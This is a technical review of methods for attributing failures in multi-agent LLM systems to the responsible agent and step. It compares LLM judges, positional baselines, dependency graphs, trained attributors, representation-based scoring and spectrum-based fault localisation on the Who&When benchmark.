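Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Captain-Agent assembled 126 of these systems, a separate team for each question, and each contributed one run of 5 to 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, contributed 58 runs of 5 to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

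Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, with and without the question's correct answer in the prompt. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the answer, then the accuracy without it.

| Procedure | Captain-Agent: agent | Captain-Agent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3 / 51.1% | 12.5 / 13.5% | 55.2 / 53.4% | 5.3 / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0% | 25.5 / 15.3% | 34.5 / 32.8% | 7.0 / 8.8% |
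| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1% | 24.0 / 16.6% | 51.7 / 36.2% | 6.9 / 6.9% |
| Random choice, as published | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

The paper's best-known results, an agent accuracy of 53.5% and a step accuracy of 14.2%, are averages over the four conditions and come from different procedures. The whole-log judge averaged 53.5% on agents and about 9% on steps, while the step-by-step judge averaged 32% on agents and 14.2% on steps.

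The whole-log judge found the faulty step in Captain-Agent's runs about as often as random guessing would. The published random-guessing baseline of 19.1% puts the judge below chance, but that baseline is too high. A random guess in a log of $n$ steps is correct with probability $1/n$. These logs have five to ten steps and an average length of 8.7, so the mean probability cannot exceed 12.6%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compute 12.0% in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, and Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) compute 12.1% in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*.

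The step scores on Magentic-One are too low to rank the procedures. They range from 3.5% to 8.8%, so each procedure found the faulty step in about two to five runs.

Knowing the right answer raised step accuracy most for the step-by-step judge on Captain-Agent's runs, from 15.3% to 25.5%. A judge that knows the company earned 90 million euros has good reason to blame the step that says "95 million". Binary search gained even more in agent accuracy, 14 points on Captain-Agent's runs and 15.5 on Magentic-One's. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but their table has exceptions, such as the whole-log judge's step accuracy on Captain-Agent's runs. Whether the judge needs the answer matters in practice because developers have the answers to their test questions but usually not to their users' questions.

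### Long logs, near misses and combined procedures

All three procedures became less accurate as Magentic-One's logs got longer, and step accuracy fell more than agent accuracy. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, each found the exact faulty step in close to 0% of cases.

Accepting near misses changes the ranking of the two judges. When verdicts within one step of the faulty step counted as correct, the step-by-step judge scored 14.7% and the whole-log judge 12.1%. When verdicts within five steps counted, the whole-log judge scored higher, with 43% against 34%, although a window of that size covers about a third of the median Magentic-One log.

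Zhang and colleagues also combined the two procedures, using the whole-log judge to pick out an agent and then the step-by-step judge to examine only that agent's actions. On Magentic-One's runs with GPT-4o, this combination had the highest step accuracy of the methods tested, but it also used the most tokens.

| Procedure on Magentic-One's runs | Step accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 4.4% | 17,106 |
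| Binary search | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Whole log, then step by step | 12.28% | 149,177 |

The combination uses more tokens than its two parts added together, probably because the judge no longer stops at false alarms about other agents and so reads further into the log, where every call repeats a longer history. It uses nearly nine times as many tokens as the whole-log procedure and finds the right step in one run out of eight.

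The reasoning models of the time, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not consistently outperform GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 raised the step-by-step judge's step accuracy on these runs to 13.8%, while DeepSeek R1 lowered it to 6.9%.

### The same procedures with newer models

Two papers from October 2026 reran the three procedures as baselines for their own specialised methods. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the code released with Who&When and kept the conditions with and without the right answer separate. They tested on half of the runs (63 from Captain-Agent's teams and 29 from Magentic-One) and averaged over three random splits of the data. Each table cell gives step accuracy on Captain-Agent's runs, then on Magentic-One's.

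| Judge | Right answer shown | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14.8 / 6.9% | 20.6 / 13.8% | 22.2 / 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 18.5 / 4.6% | 24.3 / 18.4% | 41.8 / 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 15.9 / 3.4% | 22.8 / 18.4% | 28.6 / 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 18.0 / 9.2% | 28.0 / 24.1% | 47.1 / 24.1% |

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, pooled all 184 runs and used three other models as judges: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They do not state whether the judges saw the right answer, so it is unclear which half of the table above their scores belong in. Each range below runs from the lowest of the three models' scores to the highest.

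| Procedure | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 60.9–64.7% |

Binary search has improved most and now finds the exact faulty step most often in nearly every comparison. Its prompt may explain the improvement, because it asks the judge only for the words "upper half" or "lower half", while the other two procedures ask for reasons. GPT-4o therefore had to choose without any written reasoning, whereas GPT-5 can reason before it replies. Weak models still do badly. With binary search, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested, found the step in 2.7% of Captain-Agent's runs, far below the 12% expected from guessing. This suggests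 that its choices leaned towards the wrong half.

The whole-log procedure has hardly improved at finding the exact faulty step. With the same change of model, binary search gained almost 20 points on Captain-Agent's runs, while the whole-log procedure gained 4. This difference doesn't fit Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' conclusion that the judge's ability, and not the procedure, determines accuracy.

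Whole-log judges may miss the faulty step partly because they miscount. They must work out the step's number themselves, starting from zero, while in the other procedures the program keeps track of the position. In Deng and colleagues' results, accepting answers that are off by one step raises whole-log scores by about 30 points and binary-search scores by 12 to 13. Naagarajan and Streif gave GPT-4o whole logs with numbered steps, and it found the labelled step in 30.2% of Captain-Agent's runs, twice the score in the table above. Their prompt differed in other ways too, and nobody in these papers tested numbering alone, but a developer could easily try it.

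The faulty step is still hard to find in long logs. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, even the specialised method of Deng and colleagues found the exact step in only 17.2% of cases with GLM-5.2, and the plain judges did worse. Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with deliberately inserted errors. None of these reruns used the strongest models available in October 2026, so they may understate what a plain judge can now do.

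### What a judge has to beat

A step accuracy of 25% on short logs is less impressive than it sounds, because always naming the second step, without reading the log, scores about as well on Captain-Agent's runs. This rule works because the labeled faulty steps are not spread evenly over a log.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that uses only position. They take the rules "always the first step", "always the middle step" and "always the last step", choose the best one on a random half of the runs and measure it on the other half. The method's positional lift is

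$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}.$$

Any rule that ignores the content should gain nothing under this measure, as long as the comparison includes that rule or a better one, so the choice of rules matters. The table shows several for Who&When. The last row, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test runs, is for a rule that uses a step's length instead of its position.

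| Rule | Captain-Agent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of first, middle and last | 15.9% (first) | 12.1% (last) |
| Best fixed step number | 26.0% (second) | 13.4% (ninth) |
| Longest step | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The best step accuracies of 2025 show no clear advantage over these rules. Zhang and colleagues' 25.5% on Captain-Agent's runs, obtained with the right answer in the prompt, is slightly below the accuracy of always naming the second step. Their 8.8% on Magentic-One's runs is below that of always naming the last. GPT-4o reached 30.2% with numbered steps, 14 points above the best of the three simple rules but only 4 above the second-step rule. Even the 14-point gain was not statistically significant after Naagarajan and Streif corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

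The newer results compare better with the simple rules, at least on short logs. GPT-5's 41.8% by binary search is well above every rule in the table. On Magentic-One's runs, its 21.8% is only two points above choosing the longest step, a gap of less than one run, since each of the 29 test runs counts for 3.4 points. The pooled scores of Deng and colleagues allow a rougher check. Always naming the second step would score about 18% on all 184 runs, even if it were wrong on every Magentic-One run. That is as good as their best whole-log judge but far below their binary search.

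Position can matter much more on other data. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed runs from τ-bench, where one agent handles airline or retail customers. In most of these failures, the agent gives up too early, often by handing the customer to a human. No single action made the task impossible, so the labelling rule places the failure where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. In three of their five groups of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and GPT-4o as a judge did worse in all three.

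That result reflects the labels more than the judges' ability. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, while the label marked the later step of giving up. When Naagarajan and Streif told a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another, but it still did not beat the last-step rule. A prompt that leaves the definition of the cause open can therefore reduce a judge's accuracy more than its misreading of the log does.

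They also checked which failures contain an action after which the task can no longer succeed. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed such an action in only 66, or 11.1%. On a separate group of 38 failures with a confirmed action, the best position rule scored 44.2%, close to the 42.5% expected from guessing in such short runs. Position is much less helpful for finding a step labeled because of an actual event than one labeled by convention.

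Some methods still beat position rules after the correction. On ProcessBench, where the judge must find the first wrong line in a mathematical solution, position rules score close to chance and two small language models clearly beat them. Several specialised systems also beat position rules on Who&When.

### When a verdict is still useful

A developer who wants to know which agent to improve first can ask a judge about a hundred failed runs and count the verdicts. Suppose the planner caused 50 of the failures, the searcher 30, and the analyst and the checker 10 each. A judge that is right half the time, and whose errors are spread evenly across the other agents, would blame the planner 33 times, the searcher 27 times and the other two 20 times each, so the agents stay in the same order but the differences between them are smaller.

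Zhang and colleagues found something similar on Magentic-One's runs. All three procedures most often attributed failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. Two of the three also matched the experts on the two agents blamed most often.

This works only if the judge's errors are spread fairly evenly across the agents. If the wrong verdicts in the example all fell on the checker, it would top the list with 50 verdicts, although it caused only 10 failures. A judge that chose steps at random would most often name the agent that acts most, so it would get the top agent right whenever that agent also causes the most failures. Agent accuracy therefore needs simple baselines too. On Magentic-One's runs, Naagarajan and Streif tried a program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. It named the right agent in 65.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o. On Captain-Agent's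 runs, GPT-4o did better, with 42.9% compared with the program's 27.8%.

Before relying on such a count, a developer can label a few dozen runs by hand and check whether the judge blames some agent too often. For a single failure, it is better to treat the judge's verdict as a place to start reading the log. The newer judges in Deng and colleagues' comparison pick a step within three steps of the labeled one in 59% to 73% of runs. Starting there would save the most reading on long logs, but judges are least reliable on those.

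## Narrowing the search with dependency graphs and trained models

One agent's mistake often reappears in the work of every agent after it. If a searcher copies a wrong figure, the analyst includes it in a total, the checker approves the total, and the final answer repeats it. The error is easiest to spot in the last step, which contradicts the task directly. A judge that assesses each step separately is likely to blame one of the later steps instead of the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination". In one failed Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look worse than the click.

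Some methods narrow the search for the faulty step by mapping which steps used which earlier results, then following the error back to where it entered. Others train a model to recognise it.

### Tracing an error through a six-step run

Suppose someone now asks the revenue system how much the German and American divisions earned together in 2024, in euros. The right answer is 90 million.

1. The planner tells the searcher to find both 2024 figures in euros and the analyst to add them.
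2. The searcher retrieves a table. Germany earned 36 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, and America earned 47 million and then 50 million.
3. The searcher summarises the table as "Germany 40, America 47", taking the American figure from the wrong year.
4. The searcher adds that the American division has 1,200 employees. It has 2,100.
5. The analyst adds 40 and 47 and writes "87 million".
6. The checker repeats the addition and approves the answer.

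DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues, first links the steps in the log. A language model works out the framework's conventions, such as that a tool's result follows the request for it, and an ordinary program applies them to the whole log. The model then adds links based on content, noting what each earlier step supplied and how the later step used it. In the example, the planner's instructions link to steps 2 and 5, the table to the summary, the summary to the sum, and the sum to the approval. No later step uses the number of employees.

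Next, the model compares every step with the requirements of the task and lists the suspicious ones. It might list steps 4, 5 and 6, and overlook step 3 because "Germany 40, America 47" looks like a reasonable summary. The model then traces where the information in each listed step came from and how later steps used the result. It follows the wrong total back from step 6 to step 5 and then to step 3, which it adds to the list. Step 4 contains an error, but that error does not affect the answer.

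Finally, the model compares the candidates. The analyst added its inputs correctly, so step 5 only passed the error on. At step 3, the searcher had the right figure, 50, but wrote 47. The model checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded. Adding 40 and 50 would have given the correct total, 90, so the model chooses step 3. It does this from the log, without rerunning the system.

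Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a similar case from Who&When, where the task was to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the count given at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had.

Long logs are harder to handle this way. DeFA splits them into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the others, so a detail missing from a summary can break the chain.

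Omissions are also hard to trace, because no step can be linked to an instruction that nobody gave. In the original revenue run, the planner never mentioned euros. FALAT, the method of Rafi and colleagues, therefore has a model describe what a good solution would involve before it sees any of the intermediate steps. It also labels each link to show, for example, whether a step builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error, corrects an old one or leads nowhere. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into subtasks and has a model write a goal, preconditions and acceptance criteria for each. A judge that compares the plan with such a list is more likely to notice the missing currency.

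### How much the links help

On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the judge model. Binary search with the same models reached at most 37.5%. When Deng and colleagues removed both the dependency links and the tracing stage, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 36.4%. It fell to 40.2% when they kept the full list of candidates but hid the links between them from the final judge. The links therefore help both in finding candidates and in choosing among them.

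Selecting the right candidate remains the weak point. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, but in about 30 out of 100 runs the judge picked another step even though the labelled one was listed.

DeFA's advantage also shrinks for a developer who only wants to know where to start reading. It came within three steps of the labeled step in 69.0% to 71.7% of runs, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a plain judge that read the whole log did slightly better.

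A dependency graph is not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave a judge their graph without the later checking stages, step accuracy on Magentic-One's runs rose from 5.2% to 19.0%, but agent accuracy fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. They suspect that the graph overloaded the judge with detail. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) also got mixed results from links alone in *BLADE*. Accuracy rose by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs they examined when a model also checked how each agent had used its source, for instance whether it had misread a correct result or faithfully repeated a wrong one. This check would distinguish the searcher's summary from the analyst's sum in the six-step run. Accuracy fell when they shuffled the links and findings among unrelated pairs of steps, so the gain did not come simply from a longer prompt.

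Checking more handovers did not reliably improve accuracy. On three of the sets, checking only the 13–23% selected using the links was at least as accurate as checking every pair. Guo and colleagues also let the final judge choose any step, even one that no check had flagged, which avoids DeFA's problem of steps being left off the candidate list.

The accuracy of these methods depends heavily on who runs them. Wang and colleagues report step accuracies of 45.6% on Captain-Agent's runs and 29.3% on Magentic-One's, without showing the judge the right answer. Rafi and colleagues ran the same method with the same family of model, DeepSeek V3.2, and got 30.0% and 10.3%. Wang and colleagues used the model's extended reasoning mode, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a developer may not reach the published accuracy.

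### The same search in cloud software

Engineers who run large websites have used dependency graphs for this purpose for much longer. Such a site usually consists of microservices, small programs that call one another. An online shop might have one for the basket, one for payments and one for stock. If the stock database becomes slow, the stock service waits for it, the basket service waits for the stock service, and customers see a slow shop. Alarms go off all along the chain. Root-cause localisation methods build a graph of the calls and search from the service with the alarm, through its dependencies, for one whose own dependencies don't explain its slowness.

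This is the same backward search as in the six-step run, but with much better information. Tracing software records the calls, so nobody has to infer the links from text. A service may answer thousands of requests an hour, so engineers know its normal response time, and many faults show up as a delay or an error code. By contrast, a group of agents may attempt a task only once, and a message with the wrong figure, "87 million", looks just like a correct one.

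Even with these advantages, published results proved too optimistic. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that simple hand-written rules matched or beat the leading models on four widely used benchmarks. They then built a harder set of 1,430 failures and tested 11 published models on it. On average, the models ranked the right cause first in 21% of cases, and the best model did so in 37%.

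Research on agents could easily repeat this history, because simple position rules already do well on Who&When and researchers have tested many of these methods mainly on that benchmark. A graph method should have to beat such rules on several benchmarks before researchers attribute its performance to the graph.

### Training a model on corrected and corrupted runs

A graph method makes several calls to a large model for every failed run (DeFA averages nearly nine). A small model trained for the task could do this in one call, but it needs many labelled examples, and human labels are slow to produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, generated the labels automatically. They collected runs of six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general research tasks, and labelled more than 2,000 of these runs in two ways.

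For a failed run, a second model, DeepSeek R1, received the log, any error messages and the right answer. It proposed a small correction to the first step, and the system continued from there. If the run still failed, the model restored the original first step and corrected the second, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success became the label.

The program picked a random step in a successful run, had DeepSeek R1 corrupt it, and let the system continue. If the run then failed, the program labelled the corrupted step as the cause. This method is called fault injection. A model trained on such runs may learn to recognise the style of the inserted errors instead of errors in general.

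The labels from failed runs have a different weakness. The published procedure tries each correction once, and a rerun can succeed by luck, so the labels tend to mark a step before the actual error. If one rerun in ten succeeds by luck, an error at the sixth step gets the right label in only 59% of cases ($0.9^5$), because any of the five earlier reruns may succeed first.

The researchers used these examples to train Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, by reinforcement learning. For each log the model produced eight answers, a formula scored them, and training made the better answers more likely. If $\hat{t}$ is the step that the model names and $t^*$ the labelled one, the score is

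$$R = F \cdot \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^*)^2}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}A\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is 1 if the agent is right and 0 otherwise. An answer with the right agent and step scores 1. With the right agent, missing by one step scores 0.80 and missing by two scores 0.57. A model that rarely hits the exact step can thus still learn which of its guesses came closest.

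Training helped a great deal. Without the right answer in the prompt, Qwen3-8B found the faulty step in 5.6% of Captain-Agent's runs and 3.5% of Magentic-One's, while the trained model, AgenTracer-8B, found it in 37.3% and 20.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model that read the whole log at once, did about as well, with 38.8% and 19.0%. The difference on Magentic-One is one run out of 58. AgenTracer-8B was clearly better at naming the agent, with about 64% on both sets of runs against Claude Sonnet 4's 50–51%.

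The researchers also tested whether AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses help other systems improve. After a failure, they gave the model the log without the right answer and passed its written reasoning to the system for the next attempt, over three rounds. The reported gains range from 4.8% for OWL, a system for general research tasks, to 14.2% for MaAS on mathematics problems. CRITIC, an older method in which GPT-4.1 criticised the work, lowered MaAS's score on GAIA by 5.5% by the third round.

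Deng and colleagues report a similar result from using DeFA's diagnoses in Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of the failures.

These gains are a good reason to try such feedback, but they are weak evidence that the named step caused the failure. Advice to check a file's year could improve the next attempt even if the feedback named the wrong agent. A stronger test would compare the feedback with equally detailed feedback about a randomly chosen step.

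### Attribution without step labels

Developers usually know from tests or user reports which runs failed, but not which step caused the failure. SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, tries to learn directly from such runs. It passes the log through an open model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and uses the numbers the model computes while processing it. SOAP doesn't train the model or ask it any questions.

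The program averages these numbers over the words of each step, which gives one vector $v_t$ per step. It collects the vectors from a set of failed runs and finds the main directions in which they vary. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. The program selects a band $C$ of directions $u_c$ and gives each step the score

$$S_t = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\langle v_t,u_c\rangle^2+\epsilon},$$

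where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step scores high if its vector has little in common with the selected directions.

This score has the same difficulty as a plain judge, since a late copy of an error can look stranger than the original. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier words. If $w_{i,t}$ is the share of attention that step $t$ pays to an earlier step $i$, the final score is

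$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

An early step's score thus rises if the later steps that draw on it look suspicious, and $\gamma$ sets by how much. In the six-step run, the strange total at step 5 would raise the score of the summary at step 3. The attention weights serve the same purpose as DeFA's links but require no calls to a judge.

Using Qwen3.5-9B and without access to the correct answers, SOAP found the faulty step in 47.6% of Captain-Agent's test runs and 34.5% of Magentic-One's. On the Captain-Agent runs, it found 39.2% without the attention weights. Adding a simple preference for early steps instead raised this only to 40.7%, so the attention weights contribute more than a bias towards the start. On another benchmark, CORRECT-Error, the attention weights added less than half a percentage point.

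SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled steps from a fifth of the runs, about 25 from Captain-Agent and 12 from Magentic-One, to choose the band of directions, the layers of the model and $\gamma$. On Captain-Agent's runs, before the attention stage, the selected band scored 39.2%, while the full set of directions scored 12.2%, about the same as guessing. On Magentic-One's runs the difference was only two points. A developer using SOAP should therefore expect to label a few dozen runs, far fewer than the thousands that AgenTracer needed.

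The table shows step accuracy on Who&When, first for Captain-Agent's runs and then for Magentic-One's. "Test half" means the half of the runs that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on. The table omits DeFA because its published scores combine both sets of runs.

| Method | Judge model | Runs | Right answer hidden | Right answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | Claude Sonnet 4 | All 184 | 38.8 / 19.0% | 40.7 / 17.2% |
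| AgenTracer-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | All 184 | 37.3 / 20.7% | 42.9 / 20.7% |
| Causal graph (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | All 184 | 45.6 / 29.3% | 52.0 / 29.3% |
| Causal graph (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | Test half | 28.6 / 3.5% | 30.7 / 4.6% |
| Binary search | GPT-5 | Test half | 41.8 / 21.8% | 47.1 / 24.1% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | Test half | 47.6 / 34.5% | 43.4 / 34.5% |

The causal graph needs a strong judge model, because a model that misreads the log also draws the wrong links. A small model performs better with SOAP than with any prompt. SOAP beats binary search with GPT-5 by about four runs on each test set, but a developer who already has the right answer would do slightly better with GPT-5 on short logs.

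### What a model represents about the faulty step

SOAP's results suggest that small models contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. The study ran the logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained a probe on labelled runs to tell faulty steps from the rest. On new runs, the prediction was the step the probe scored highest.

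On Captain-Agent's runs, the probes found the faulty step in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model. Prompting the same models found it in 11.1% to 23.8%, using the best of three prompts for each model. On Magentic-One's runs, the probes found it in 17.9% to 28.6% of cases and prompting in 3.6% to 17.9%. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and conclude that the models can identify the step but fail to report it.

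That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of the gap. A probe can also learn features that merely correlate with the label, such as a step's length or the agent's role. On Magentic-One's runs, choosing the longest step scores within the probes' range. On Captain-Agent's runs, the probes clearly beat the known simple rules. But Zheng and colleagues trained probes at two places in every layer and do not explain how they chose the one they report. If they chose the one that scored best on the test runs, its score would be inflated.

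They also tried to make the models use this information. They looked for attention heads, which are small components of the model, that tended to focus on the labelled step in the training runs, and for other heads that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. On a new log, the program takes a vote among the first group of heads to choose a step, then adjusts the second group to make the model more likely to write that step's number. This procedure, which they call grafting, gave higher step accuracy than the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs. On Captain-Agent's runs, accuracy rose to between 22.2% and 38.1%. This shows that the vote is often more accurate than the model's own answer, but not that the model already had the right answer and failed to give it, because the program pushes the model towards whichever step wins the vote.

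The study's most practical result may be its baseline, for which Zheng and colleagues prompted five large commercial models from 2026 without probes, graphs or training. These models found the faulty step in 42.9% (Sonnet 5) to 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) of Captain-Agent's runs and in 25.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 39.3% (Opus 4.8) of Magentic-One's. Zheng and colleagues call the advantage over small models on Magentic-One's longer runs modest, but the small models scored between 0% and 10.7% there with the same kind of prompt. Several of the large models match or exceed the best specialised results in the table. The comparison is rough because, judging by the percentages, there were only 63 and 28 test runs, and Zheng and colleagues do not state whether the models were given the right answer. To show that a graph still helps, its developers would have to compare one of these models using the graph with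 the same model reading only the log.

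## Comparing failed and successful runs

Methods that use a judge, a dependency graph or a trained model all analyze the log of one failed run. If the system can repeat the task, it will often succeed on some attempts, and a developer can look for actions that are common in the failures and rare in the successes. Programmers have long searched for faults in ordinary software this way. The comparison requires many extra runs, but nobody has to judge whether a particular step looks wrong.

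### Suspiciousness scores

Spectrum-based fault localisation starts with some tests that a program passes and others that it fails. A tool records which parts of the program each test executes, and this record is called the spectrum. A formula then gives each part a suspiciousness score, which rises as more failing tests execute the part and falls as more passing tests do. The programmer inspects the highest-scoring parts first. When the method is applied to agents, runs replace tests and actions replace program parts.

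Let $n_f$ and $n_s$ be the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain an action, and $N_f$ and $N_s$ the total numbers of failed and successful runs. Two widely used formulas are

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{n_f}{\sqrt{N_f\,(n_f+n_s)}}, \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{n_f/N_f}{n_f/N_f + n_s/N_s}.$$

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failed runs that contain the action and the failure rate among runs that contain it. Tarantula compares how common the action is in failed and successful runs, so an action equally common in both scores 0.5.

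Suppose the revenue system attempts its question ten times and fails six times. In action A, the analyst adds euros to dollars. In one run with A, the checker notices the error and the system still succeeds. In action B, the planner leaves out the currency. In action C, the searcher takes a figure from the wrong year.

| Action | Failed runs (of 6) | Successful runs (of 4) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
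| A: analyst mixes currencies | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| B: planner omits the currency | 6 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| C: searcher uses the wrong year | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Ochiai ranks A first because A occurs in most of the failed runs, while Tarantula ranks C first because no successful run contains it. C would score 1.00 even if it had occurred in only one failed run. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) gives a similar example from ordinary code, in which a block that only failing tests execute gets the maximum score of 1.000.

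Ten runs are too few to establish whether an action contributed to the failures. If an action had no influence on the outcome and occurred in six of the ten runs, at least five of those six would be failures about 12% of the time. If it occurred in only two runs, both would be failures one time in three. A log can contain dozens of different actions, so some will score highly by chance.

The planner's omission is the earliest decisive error, yet Tarantula gives it a neutral score. Comparing runs misses a mistake that an agent makes every time, because there are no runs without it. Looking for drops in prefix value misses such mistakes too. The omission's high Ochiai score isn't evidence against the planner, because anything that happens in all ten runs, including the user's question, scores 0.77.

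### FAMAS

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technique to multi-agent systems in a program called FAMAS. When a task fails, FAMAS has the system rerun it 20 times and compares the actions logged in all 21 runs.

In one example, Magentic-One had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. It searched the web with a poor description at step 3 and made the same kind of search at step 21. Failed reruns often contained this search and its wrong results, while in successful reruns Magentic-One usually searched differently. A language-model judge given only the failed log attributed the failure to a step with a "file not found" message.

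Agents describe the same action in different words from run to run, so the program must group matching descriptions before counting them. A language model splits each log into small chunks and rewrites them as triples of agent, action and resulting state, such as "web agent, searches for the paper, gets irrelevant pages". The program sorts the triples by agent, and the model then groups those whose actions and states mean the same thing.

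The results depend on how finely the model groups actions. If it puts "adds the two figures" and "converts the dollars and adds the two figures" together, the analyst's mistake is counted as an action that occurs in every run. If it separates every difference in wording, each action occurs only once, leaving nothing to compare across runs. *SemLoc* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary programs, where passing and failing tests often execute the same statements and differ only in the values they compute. Including the resulting state in each triple helps FAMAS distinguish such cases.

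FAMAS scores each group with

$$S = \alpha\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma)\,K, \qquad K = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\tilde n_f}{\tilde n_f+u_f}+\frac{\tilde n_f}{\tilde n_f+\tilde n_s}\right).$$

$K$ comes from an older formula, Kulczynski2, which takes the ordinary average of the two shares in Ochiai. Here $u_f$ is the number of failed runs without the action. The counts $\tilde n_f$ and $\tilde n_s$ are the same as $n_f$ and $n_s$, except that a run containing the action $m$ times counts as $0.9^{m-1}$ instead of 1. This lowers the scores of routine actions, such as planning, that recur throughout many runs.

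The other factors are specific to agents. $\beta$ is the action's share of everything its agent did, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the action. These two factors prevent very active agents from dominating the ranking. $\alpha$ raises the score of actions that recur in the failed run being diagnosed. If an action occurs $m_0$ times in that run, $\alpha = 1+\log_{1/0.9} m_0$, which is 1 for one occurrence and 7.6 for two. Since $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together can at most quadruple a score, the formula strongly favours repeated actions.

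### How well FAMAS works

FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.61% of the 184 failed runs in Who&When and the right action in 29.35%. The table compares its formula with three older ones applied to the same reruns. Each cell gives agent accuracy, then action accuracy.

| Formula | Captain-Agent | Magentic-One | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 55.6 / 23.8% | 62.1 / 41.4% | 57.6 / 29.4% |
| Ochiai | 50.8 / 19.8% | 62.1 / 25.9% | 54.4 / 21.7% |
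| Kulczynski2 | 50.8 / 19.8% | 62.1 / 24.1% | 54.4 / 21.2% |
| Tarantula | 0 / 0% | 8.6 / 6.9% | 2.7 / 2.2% |

Tarantula fails almost completely because many actions tie for first place. Every action that occurs only in failed runs scores 1.00, and Ge and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it alone ranks first. If all 21 runs fail, the formula has no successful runs to compare them with. Ochiai can still rank the actions, but only by how many of the failed runs contain them.

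FAMAS correctly identifies 15 more actions than Kulczynski2, and ten of these are in Magentic-One's runs, which are longer and give actions more chances to repeat. When Ge and colleagues removed $\alpha$ and the discount for repeated occurrences, the total fell from 54 to 43. Removing $\beta$ or $\gamma$ alone lowered it by only three. They tried several values of the discount on the same 184 runs, with totals between 46 and 54, so the published accuracy may be slightly optimistic.

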